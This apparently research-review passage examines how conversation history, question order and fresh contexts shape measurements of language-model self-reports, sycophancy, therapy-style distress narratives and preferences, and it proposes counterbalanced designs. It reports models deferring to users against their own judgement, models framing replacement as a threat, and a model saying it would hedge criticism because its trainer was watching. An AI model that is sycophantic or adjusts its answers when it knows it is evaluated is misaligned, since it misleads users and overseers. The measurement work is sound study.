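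Sandhan and colleagues kept or cut the conversation history to test how repeatable a model's answers were. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did the same to test whether the answers matched the model's behaviour.

### Stated intentions and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that models gave coherent personality profiles that failed to predict their choices. The models answered the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations. The questionnaire measured the Big Five, broad traits that predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The failure could therefore have come from the models, the questionnaire or the use of separate conversations.

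Kocielnik and colleagues added items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Such intentions correlate with people's behaviour at about 0.47. Each item names a specific action and situation, such as "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas", which models rated from 1 to 7. Big Five items cover only general traits, such as whether the model sees itself as talkative.

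Eleven models did four tasks. In the sycophancy task, they judged moral dilemmas, then judged them again after the user suggested the opposite answer. In the honesty task, they answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. In a card game where a bad card wiped out the round's winnings, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In the implicit-bias task, they sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between social groups.

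Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, each built around a different policy. For sycophancy, these were independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. Each model answered both versions under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour. The prompts did not include an instruction to act consistently. The table shows the average correlation between self-report and behaviour within a model, and how well each measure in one kind of session predicted the same measure in the other.

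| Task | Link in one conversation | Link in separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

(The links use stated intention, except for honesty, which uses attitude.)

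For sycophancy, the link between the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour on the task disappeared when the two were in separate conversations. The models described themselves in much the same way in both kinds of session, but their behaviour in one kind didn't predict their behaviour in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the link disappeared because the models behaved differently when the questionnaire was no longer visible.

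Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a positive overall link between questionnaire answers and behaviour when the two were in separate conversations. Compared with a single conversation, the link fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3-235B's link, one of the strongest in a single conversation, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The Big Five didn't predict behaviour in either setting, so a visible questionnaire isn't enough to produce a link. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

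### How the score shapes the correlations

The behaviour score measures how well a model's behaviour matched the policy in the questionnaire. When the task was in a separate conversation, it mentioned no policy, so the researchers scored the same behaviour against both policies. Some of the correlations are therefore easy to misread.

Suppose a model rates unbiased sorting at 6 and fast, intuitive sorting at 3, then sorts the words in the same stereotyped way every time. Its sorting matches the unbiased policy poorly and the intuitive one well. The higher rating goes with the poorer match, so the correlation between rating and match is −1, even though the model's behaviour never changed.

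The negative links for implicit bias therefore show that models tend to favour one policy and act in line with the other, not that a stronger intention to be fair makes a model more biased. The simpler explanation is that the models' stereotyped associations hardly responded to the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compare the result to people whose efforts to suppress a stereotype backfire.

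The same arithmetic affects sycophancy. When a model rates independence above deference, its correlation in separate conversations is positive if it defers less than half the time and negative if it defers more than that. An average of −0.07 could therefore include some models that act as they say they will and others that do the opposite.

In the paper's plots, the points for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias form two clusters, one for each policy. Only the card game shows a gradual relationship within each policy. For the other three tasks, the 54 pairs from each model are closer to a comparison of two averages than to 54 independent pieces of evidence.

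### What a questionnaire does to the next task

The behaviour itself is easier to interpret than the correlations. The table shows the averages for two tasks, depending on which questionnaire came first.

| Questionnaire in the context | Gave way to the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| on independent judgement, or on avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| on deferring when uncertain, or on seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
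| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| none | 55% | 8.9 |

The change was largest in Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, which usually deferred in a fresh context but almost never did in some tests that followed the independence questionnaire in the same session. A safety test run after the questionnaire would have found almost no sycophancy in models that deferred more than half the time without it.

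Kocielnik and colleagues say models tend to adopt whatever policy they have just evaluated. The card game fits this, since questions about seeking gains doubled the number of cards. Sycophancy fits only partly, because even the questionnaire about deferring made models defer less than they did with no questionnaire. The Big Five questionnaire cut deference by 38 points, though it mentions neither policy. Answering any questionnaire about itself may make a model less likely to defer, and the policy in the questionnaire may then raise or lower deference from that level. A neutral questionnaire of the same length, such as one about geography, would show whether the questions have to be about the model.

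It is also unclear whether the questions or the model's answers to them changed its behaviour. The researchers compared the two versions of the questionnaire under matching settings. If a model acts on its stated intentions, larger differences in intentions between the versions should come with larger differences in behaviour. They did in the card game (a correlation of +0.46) but not for sycophancy (−0.02). The words "independent judgement" may therefore have had their effect regardless of the rating the model gave them. Planting low ratings in the transcript for some runs and high ones for others would test this directly.

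People also act differently after questions about their intentions, but the effect is much smaller. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour. In *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, overweight and obese people who filled in a Theory of Planned Behavior questionnaire later reported slightly more exercise than a control group (d = 0.20). Researchers disagree about the human evidence. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as the review by Wood and colleagues, point out that their own review reached a different conclusion, and they see only a limited case for using the effect in public health.

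### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's self-report might match its behaviour. The two may have a common cause, a tendency the model learned in training, or the visible questionnaire may prime the behaviour that follows. Only a common cause should still produce a match when the questionnaire is in a separate conversation. If both operate, the match would weaken but not disappear.

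The sycophancy result looks like priming, and the change from 0% to 55% is stronger evidence for this than the change in the correlation. Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, but most of the evidence comes from a few models. In separate conversations, the correlation was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3-235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.15 or below for seven others, so the average of +0.53 describes none of these models well. The check on matching settings also doesn't work for this task, because the two honesty policies, adjusting confidence to be accurate and keeping it stable, aren't opposites.

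The questionnaire can also change behaviour without changing the correlation, if it raises every score by a similar amount. In the honesty task, models revised their confidence about three times as much with the questionnaire in context as without it, although the two kinds of session used slightly different measures.

A match between self-report and behaviour across conversations may not come from training, because the paired sessions shared a temperature, a seed and a system prompt, any of which could have influenced both. The researchers attribute some of the stability of the self-reports to the system prompts. To show that training is the cause, a study would have to compare versions of a model with different training, or find the match when the two sessions use different system prompts.

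A mismatch between a model's self-report and its behavior doesn't show that the model has no disposition. A model that gives way to users in every fresh conversation has a stable tendency to be sycophantic, even if it wrongly reports that it doesn't.

### A therapy interview with its history removed

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) cut a psychotherapy-style conversation in *When AI Takes the Couch*. They treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as clients and asked about their past, fears and failures. The models described their initial training as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment, and replacement by a newer model as a constant threat. Claude repeatedly declined to act as a client.

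These stories could build up during the interview, with each gloomy answer providing material for the next. To test this, the researchers ran 200 sessions with five versions of the three products, using the same 11 open questions and two unrelated tasks each time. In half the sessions, each session was a single conversation. In the other half, the researchers asked each question in a new chat, repeating the opening instructions. These instructions made the model a therapy client or the subject of an autobiographical interview, in either a warm or a neutral tone.

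The researchers coded the answers for 11 themes, including shame, pressure from evaluation, fear of replacement and limits on what the model may do. Sessions that kept the conversation history contained slightly more of these themes in total (standardised difference g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41).

This result makes a large average effect of history unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a modest one. At g = 0.41, the average session with history would contain more themes than about 66% of the sessions without it. The researchers' tests ruled out differences larger than 0.5 in either direction, but not differences larger than 0.3. The results also varied between products. History clearly increased the number of themes in Grok's fast version, but the results for the other four versions were uncertain.

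Over the first ten questions, the number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 per question in sessions that kept the history and fell by 0.037 per question in sessions that reset it. If both kinds of session had started with the same number of themes and diverged steadily at these rates, their totals would have differed by more than the 3.6% the paper reports. Answers in the reset sessions therefore probably contained more of these themes than the others near the beginning and fewer near the end, so the differences partly cancelled out in the totals.

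Khadangi and colleagues give some weight to the first answers, which contained 2.33 themes on average in both conditions. But the two conditions are identical at the first question, when there is no history to remove, so any difference could only be chance. It is more useful to know that the first answers already contained more than two of the themes on average. This is partly because the question asked what stood out about the model's earliest "days", which invited an answer about training.

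The last question has a similar problem. It asked which themes the model noticed repeating when it returned to "the earlier conversation". The reset sessions had no earlier conversation, but their answers still contained 75% as many themes as those from the sessions with history, so the models evidently didn't need a transcript to produce them. The 25% drop is harder to interpret, because a question about repetition makes little sense when there is nothing to look back on.

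### Themes without distress

The total number of themes is also a poor measure of how distressed a model sounds. In a separate experiment, Khadangi and colleagues told models to refer to themselves in the third person and use unemotional language. Shame appeared in 42% of answers in ordinary therapy sessions but in none of the 175 answers given under these instructions. Yet the total number of themes hardly changed (g = −0.07), partly because 99% of the 175 answers mentioned limits or constraints.

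An answer about limits can be a plain, accurate description of a language model. If removing the history had replaced shame with such descriptions, the total might not have changed. So the small effect of a reset on the total is weak evidence that history doesn't affect the emotional content of the stories.

Some of the themes come from the questions themselves. The question that drew the most themes, about 4.5 per answer, asked how the model relates to people who evaluate or rely on it, and pressure from evaluation is one of the themes. The researchers also replaced the therapy session with a performance review and found no clear drop in the total number of themes. They take this as evidence of a stable pattern outside therapy. But the review used the same questions about fear, failure and evaluation, so models would probably have mentioned these subjects in any setting.

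### Anxiety scores and the interviewer's manner

In another experiment of 100 sessions, Khadangi and colleagues varied the interviewer's manner and kept the conversation history throughout. After 13 open questions and two unrelated tasks, the models took the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. For people, a score of 10 or more indicates moderate or severe anxiety.

| Interviewer's manner | Average score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
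|---|---|---|
| warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| cognitive therapist | 14.0 | 96% |
| neutral interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| asked the model not to claim feelings if misleading | 0.00 | 0% |

A 13-point difference on a 21-point scale is very large. Anyone who describes these models as anxious would have to explain why the anxiety vanished under a neutral interviewer. Recognising the test doesn't explain the difference, because the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions when asked afterwards.

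However, the conditions differed in more than warmth. The warm and cognitive therapists addressed the model as a client, while the neutral interviewer called it a respondent and asked it to avoid reassuring language. The cognitive therapist also had it look for a sweeping negative belief in each answer and then restate the answer in more balanced terms. In the 200-session experiment, which varied role and warmth independently, the therapy role increased the themes (g = 0.50), while warmth if anything reduced them (g = −0.27, interval −0.55 to 0.01). That experiment didn't measure anxiety, but its results suggest the client role may have mattered more than warmth.

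The anxiety experiment also can't separate the effect of the interviewer's manner from the effect of the conversation it produced. Before the GAD-7 began, a model in a therapy session had written 13 answers about fear, failure and criticism, all still in its context. Giving the GAD-7 in a fresh context, directly after each set of opening instructions, would show how much of the 13 points came from those answers. Without that comparison, the finding that history changes the themes little can't be extended to the anxiety scores.

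Changing the format of the questionnaires could change the scores as much as changing the interviewer. In the first part of the study, the therapy clients received each questionnaire either one item per turn or all at once. The table gives the score from the one-item-per-turn format first, then the score from the all-at-once format.

| Model | GAD-7 anxiety (0–21) | Penn State worry (16–80) |
|---|---|---|
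| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 → 0 | 80 → 16 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 → 0 | 47 → 16 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 → 0 | 27 → 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 → 7 | 51 → 46 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 → 19 | 76 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 → 16 | 49 → 76 |

ChatGPT with Extended Thinking went from the highest possible worry score to the lowest. Khadangi and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Grok often identified a questionnaire when they saw all of it and then gave healthy answers. GPT-4's Big Five scores were similarly more flattering in longer prompts. Gemini also identified questionnaires but often continued to report symptoms, and its scores on these two rose. So recognizing a questionnaire doesn't by itself determine whether scores rise or fall. The table has only one score for each model and format, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

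### What a reset leaves in place

At first sight the two studies disagree. Removing a questionnaire transformed sycophantic behaviour, while removing an interview barely changed the number of themes. But the researchers removed different things. Write $f$ for the framing, such as the instruction to be a therapy client, $h$ for the earlier questions and answers, and $q$ for the current question. The effect of the whole conversation on an answer $a$ is then

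$$p(a \mid f, h, q) - p(a \mid q) = \underbrace{[\,p(a \mid f, h, q) - p(a \mid f, q)\,]}_{\text{earlier turns}} + \underbrace{[\,p(a \mid f, q) - p(a \mid q)\,]}_{\text{framing}}.$$

Khadangi and colleagues repeated the framing in every new chat, so their reset measured only the effect of the earlier turns. Even if that effect were zero, the framing could still account for most of what the models said. Kocielnik and colleagues included the policy only in the questionnaire, so moving the questionnaire to another conversation removed both the policy and the model's answers. This allowed a larger effect but made it harder to tell which of the two caused it.

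Kocielnik and colleagues also put the same character description, one of 30 such as a retired businessman or a youth pastor, into the system prompt of both conversations. The correlation between openness scores across sessions rose to 0.61, from 0.01 under the ordinary settings, and the correlation for stated intentions rose from 0.53 to 0.67. But none of the nine models that had lost the overall link between self-report and behaviour regained it. A model's self-description can therefore stay similar across separate conversations because both prompts contain the same character description, and still be a poor guide to what the model will do.

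Some studies instead leave the transcript in place and tell the model to disregard it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), deleting a conversation that contained a false claim restored the original behaviour in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but telling the model to disregard it did so in only two. When Khadangi and colleagues told models midway through therapy not to treat their earlier self-descriptions as memories, the next five answers contained an average of 0.67 fewer themes each than the five before. An authoritative correction stating that the client felt no shame or fear produced no clear reduction. It also named shame, fear and punishment again, repeating some of the words it was meant to cancel.

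## Randomised order, counterbalancing and fresh contexts

A researcher with several questions can put each one in a fresh context, ask them all in one fixed order, or ask them in an order that changes at random between conversations. These designs measure different things. Write $w(h)$ for the share of conversations in which the history $h$ comes before the question $q$. The result for an answer $a$ is then

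$$\bar p(a \mid q) = \sum_h w(h)\, p(a \mid q, h).$$

Asking a question in a fresh context measures the model's answer with no earlier items. Using a fixed order measures the answer after one particular series of questions, averaged over the model's own replies to them. Using a random order measures the average answer across all the histories that the researcher sampled.

### What randomising does to an order effect

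Suppose a researcher asks a model two questions in a row, whether it supports a tax on sugar and whether it supports a tax on salt. In this invented example, the probability of a "yes" is 0.70 for whichever question comes first and 0.50 for whichever comes second.

| Design | Sugar tax | Salt tax | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Sugar always first | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
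| Salt always first | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| Random order | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Randomising removes the false gap between the taxes, but the order effect is as large as before. In every conversation, support for the second tax is 20 points lower than it would have been if the model had been asked about it first. The 60% is an average of 70% for a tax asked about first and 50% for one asked about second, so the model never has a 60% chance of saying "yes" to either question.

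The comparison between the taxes is correct only because both lose the same amount of support in second place. If salt lost 20 points there and sugar lost nothing, a random order would give averages of 70% for sugar and 60% for salt, a false gap of 10 points. Longer questionnaires also move the average further from the fresh-context answer. With ten questions, each comes first in only a tenth of the conversations, so if support were 50% in every later place, the average would be 52%.

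### Separate calls and repeated draws

The most direct control is a new call for each item, containing only the system prompt and the item. Temkit recommends this for consequential judgments but warns that it costs more, because the provider can't reuse its earlier computation on a shared transcript. Separate calls can still be faster than a continuing conversation. On Llama-3.3-70B, Kreutner and colleagues' survey took 3 hours 22 minutes with separate calls and 9 hours 29 minutes as continuing conversations, even though their software reuses computation where it can. Listing all the questions in one prompt took 1 hour 35 minutes.

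The software can also undermine the separation between conversations. Kang generated some test conversations in batches of 64, and later found that a newer version of the software gave distorted output when it processed several conversations at once. Kang then repeated all six affected checks one conversation at a time, and the conclusions held.

Each item needs several draws, because a single draw from a model that picks one of two options 70% of the time has a 30% chance of showing the other. The standard error of a share from $n$ independent draws is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.7$, that is 14 percentage points with ten draws and 3 points with 200.

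Extra draws don't make up for a small number of items. Temkit's analysis used 8,387 bias scores, but they came from only 63 items, and scores for the same item tended to be similar. With about 133 scores per item and a correlation of 0.066 between them, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{8387}{1 + 132 \times 0.066} \approx 860$$

independent scores.

### Balancing which item comes first

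The simplest way to vary the order is to reshuffle the items for each conversation and record the resulting order. Kreutner and colleagues' software can do this automatically. It can also reverse the questionnaire, but that alone leaves the middle items in the middle.

Shuffling balances the order only on average. In 200 shuffled conversations with ten items, a given item comes first about 20 times, give or take four. In 20 conversations it might never come first. A Latin square removes this variation. It is a set of $n$ orders of $n$ items in which every item takes every position exactly once. For four items, one Latin square is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

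That square has a weakness. B directly follows A in three of the four orders and never directly follows C or D, so any effect of A on B will look like a property of B. A Williams design, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, also balances the neighbours. For four items it can be

- A B D C
- B C A D
- C D B A
- D A C B

Each of the 12 possible neighbouring pairs, such as A then B, now occurs once. For ten items, the first order is 1, 2, 10, 3, 9, 4, 8, 5, 7, 6. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous order, with 10 becoming 1. An odd number of items needs twice as many orders as there are items.

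Balancing which items are adjacent is enough when each item affects only the next one. But a language model receives the whole transcript, so the first item can still affect the tenth. This construction partly balances these longer-range effects when the number of items is even. Every order then also appears in reverse, so each item comes somewhere before each other item in exactly half of the orders. The design doesn't balance larger combinations, so it can miss an effect that depends on two particular earlier questions.

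### Swapping the options

The options within a question need balancing as well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which they would prefer of two states of the world, labelled "Option A" and "Option B", and then repeated the question with the states swapped. The swap changes a state's letter and position together, so a researcher needs four versions of the question, giving each state each letter in each position, to distinguish a bias towards the letter A from a bias towards the first position.

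When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by sticking to one letter. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as an even split, and for many models this made the fitted preferences clearly better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

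An ordinary bias towards one letter would look the same, since it would decide only the close choices. It could also make a real preference look like an even split. Suppose a model's preference for the car adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, and labelling an option A adds 5 to that option's log-odds. The car's log-odds are then 6 as option A and −4 as option B, or probabilities of 0.998 and 0.018. Their average is 0.51, close to indifference. Without the letter bias, the model would choose the car 73% of the time.

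Averaging the log-odds instead gives $(6 - 4)/2 = 1$, which recovers the 73%, provided the letter adds the same amount in both versions. This method requires token probabilities, because in ten draws of each version the model would probably choose the car every time in the first and never in the second.

Order effects that have opposite signs under the two labellings can also cancel out when averaged, so a study should report each labelling separately, as Kang does.

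### Filler, neutral histories and mixed items

In experiments on people, a filler task between two questions gives them time to forget the first. It can't do the same for a model while the first question is still in the transcript. The extra text may still weaken that question's effect, as a long technical conversation weakened the effect of user profiles in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Some software drops or summarises old turns to save space, so if the effect disappears, that may be the cause rather than the filler.

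A neutral history replaces the earlier items with unrelated exchanges of the same total length, such as factual questions with short answers. Like a neutral prime, it shows how much of the effect comes from having any earlier turns at all. The neutral text needs testing on each model, because Temkit's factual exchanges clearly moved the answers of one small model but not those of another.

When separate calls aren't practical, Temkit advises mixing items with opposite expected answers to prevent long runs of "yes" or "no". In a test of this advice, three models each judged 21 items in one conversation. In the sorted order, clearly good items came first, then ambiguous ones, then clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14, which Temkit attributes to the models' own growing history. But the clearly bad items begin at about position 14, so most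 of the rise could have occurred in fresh contexts too.

In the mixed order, the answers showed no clear trend with position, but they differed more from the fresh-context answers (d = −0.46) than the sorted-order answers did (d = −0.07). Mixing is still useful because it stops an item's quality from being confused with its position, but this experiment gives no reason to think that mixing brings answers closer to those from fresh contexts.

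### A design for ten items

Suppose a researcher wants to know which tasks a model prefers and whether the order of the questions affects its choices. The study has three conditions and ten items, each a forced choice between two tasks.

| Condition | What comes before the item | Answers per item | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | nothing | 200 | 2,000 |
| Sequence | zero to nine other items, with the model's answers | 200 | 2,000 |
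| Neutral | one to nine factual exchanges of similar length | 180 | 1,800 |

For the sequence condition, the researcher uses a ten-item Williams design ten times, randomly assigning the items to the numbers 1 to 10 each time. This produces 100 orders, each run twice. In the first run, a coin toss decides which task in each item is option A, and the second run swaps options A and B in every item. Across the resulting 200 conversations, each item appears in each position 20 times. The other two conditions also use both option orders equally often, and the neutral condition uses each number of exchanges 20 times per item.

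The order effect for an item is the share of answers choosing a given task when the item is in positions 2 to 10, minus the share in fresh contexts. The 20 answers with the item in first position follow no earlier items, so they should match the fresh condition apart from chance. If they don't, the software probably has a fault.

For example, suppose the model chooses to edit an essay in 140 of 200 fresh contexts (70%) and in 99 of the 180 later positions (55%). The order effect is −15 points, with a standard error of

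$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{180}} \approx 0.049.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −25 to −5 points. The formula for this interval works for a single item because each answer comes from a different conversation. For an average over items, the researcher should resample whole conversations, because answers within one conversation can influence each other.

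Suppose the model chooses the essay 65% of the time after neutral exchanges. The earlier items would account for 10 of the 15 points, but the interval for that difference is about −20 to 0. The study provides good evidence that the conversation made the model choose the essay less often, but weaker evidence that the content of the earlier items did.

If order has no effect, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one of ten 95% intervals will exclude zero. Using 99.5% intervals lowers this to about 5%, and the essay's result would still exclude zero. The average size of the effects also needs a baseline, because sampling error would make it about 4 points for items like this one even if order had no effect.

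The data can also give a first indication of which earlier item matters, because each item comes before each other item in 100 of the 200 conversations and after it in the other 100. But there are 90 such comparisons, each with a standard error of up to 7 points, and four or five of them would look significant by chance. Any promising pair should be tested in a new two-item study with both possible first answers planted.

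### Checking for saturation

Before running the full study, the researcher should check whether the answers vary enough to show an effect. If all 200 fresh answers to an item are the same, the other answer could still have a probability of up to about 1.5%. Checking whether an item meets Kang's 99% threshold therefore requires token probabilities or about 300 identical draws. Finding no order effect on an item whose answers are all the same is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because a large change in log-odds could go unnoticed.

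A model can also give identical answers without having a strong preference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which models had to take an action 1% of the time. When the prompt included no source of randomness and no procedure for creating one, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples. A model that can't vary its behaviour on purpose may also give the same reply every time when it has no preference between two tasks. Swapping the options in half the trials helps detect this, because a model that always replies "A" will then choose each task equally often.

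Changing a quantity in a saturated item, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the sums of money, can bring the model closer to a real choice. The researcher should make these changes in a pilot and then keep the items fixed, so that the selection of items doesn't depend on their order effects.

A report of the study should give:

- the system prompt, the full wording, the temperature and a dated model name, since Temkit notes that providers can replace the model behind an undated one;
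- the share choosing each task for every item, condition and version of the options, with saturated items marked;
- the order effects with their direction and intervals, and the average answer at each position;
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies in each condition.

Missing verdicts can look like an order effect. In Temkit's experiment, 9.7% of replies in fresh contexts contained no clear verdict, compared with 6.3% after mostly-"no" histories.

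### How published studies ask about preferences

| Study | Format | Earlier turns | Checks on order or history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | pairs of outcomes | none, except programming logs in one test | both option orders; no series of preference questions |
| Anthropic, interviews | one of 41 opening questions, then follow-ups | kept | varied and leading interviewers |
| Anthropic, during training | 41 fixed questions | kept in one format, removed in the other | no separate results for the two formats |
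| Anthropic, task choices | pairs of tasks | not specified | not specified |

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in a fresh context and mostly ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Their main claim is that larger models have coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Fresh contexts suit this claim because a model can't avoid cycles by reading its earlier choices, as it could in one long conversation.

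They tested the effect of history with only one kind of material, logs of a programming task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose between outcomes after reading a log, and their preferences correlated strongly with those from direct questions. In a further test of seven outcomes, preferences hardly changed as the log grew. These results suggest that earlier technical work has little effect on preferences, but earlier preference questions are more likely to influence the answers, and the logs contained none. A few individual choices could also have changed despite the high correlation over many outcomes.

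Anthropic deliberately sampled many conversation histories by having another Claude model interview Mythos 5.1 about 25 times on each opening question, with varying styles, personas and follow-ups. Mythos 5.1 rated the aspects of its situation at 4.41 on average, on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). Its ratings differed by 0.69 points on average between interviewers instructed to lead it in a positive direction and those instructed to do the opposite. This difference measures the interviewer's influence, which is a history effect, but not the influence of question order.

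Anthropic also questioned versions of the model at regular intervals during training, asking the 41 questions "both individually and consecutively". Comparing the two formats would show how much the earlier questions changed the answers, and Anthropic could publish that comparison without collecting new data.

To measure task preferences, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs drawn from 3,640 realistic tasks over 50 rounds, then fitted a rating to each task. If every task appeared in every round, the model made 91,000 choices, out of about 6.6 million possible pairs. If positions were randomised, each task would come first in roughly half of its pairs, so a position bias would mostly add noise to the ratings. Carryover from earlier choices would be a more serious concern if all the choices came from one conversation.

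Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also used these formats, with separate parts for automated interviews, manual interviews and task preferences. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, whose welfare assessment "contained few surprises", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Are isolated questions artificial?

Sandhan and colleagues call a questionnaire of isolated items a "Disney World test" because it ignores the conversations in which people use models. They give the example of an AI tutor whose developer gave it an intended personality. If that personality shifts during conversations with students, a test in fresh contexts will miss the change. Temkit recommends fresh contexts for consequential verdicts, and Camuffo and colleagues recommend separate prompts when scores need to be independent.

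Each recommendation is right for its own purpose. Studying how an AI tutor behaves with students requires the conversation histories that tutors really have. But someone who uses a model to judge job applicants needs to know how it would have judged each applicant if it had seen no others first, since nobody should lose an interview because of who came before them, even in a realistic queue.

In terms of the formula at the start of this section, the disagreement is about the weights $w(h)$. Suppose a model recommends a cautious investment 80% of the time in a fresh context and 50% of the time late in a conversation, and a quarter of users ask about it in their first message. Its rate in use is then

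$$0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.575.$$

Both 80% and 57.5% are correct. A regulator interested in the advice people receive needs the 57.5% figure. A developer comparing two versions of the model might prefer the 80% figure, because it doesn't change when users start having longer conversations.

A test that keeps the conversation history can still be unrealistic. Sandhan and colleagues' histories consisted of up to 119 earlier personality items, which few users would ask, and they acknowledge that their questionnaires may not represent real conversations. Jain and colleagues used more realistic histories, taken from two weeks of people's own chats. A fresh context is realistic for the first message of a chat or for a program that sends each item in a separate call.

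Temkit accepts that the savings from a shared conversation may be worth some distortion for low-stakes ratings. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery layout for reproducing the answers of human survey groups. Their recommendation doesn't show which layout is best for measuring a model's own preferences, because there are no human answers to match.

### What a fresh context leaves in place

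A fresh context removes earlier questions and answers, but the system prompt can still determine the result. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians by adding a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before the question. Its preferences as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. Temkit points out that commercial services may also add system prompts and filters that researchers can't see.

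A fresh context still includes the question's wording and its options, which give the model something to compare. A forced choice between a car and $3,000 doesn't show whether the model would mention either one if asked what it wanted. Testing several wordings in fresh contexts shows how much the answer depends on a particular phrase.

A product's memory feature and notes from earlier sessions can also bring old material into a new chat. Researchers can avoid this by calling the model directly with no memory attached, or by switching memory off and checking what the system loads. If the study is about a product that people use with memory on, researchers also need to test it with memory on.

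A model may still recognise that it is in a test. A single item gives it fewer clues than a full questionnaire, but an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B" is also a clue. Anthropic says that awareness of being evaluated may affect its welfare results and that it can't yet separate this influence from the others. In the interviews during training, even the questions asked individually came with a document explaining why Anthropic was asking. In one reply, the model said it would hedge its criticism of Anthropic more because it knew its audience was also its trainer. Repeating the questions without the document would show how much of that caution the document caused, though the model might still guess who was asking.
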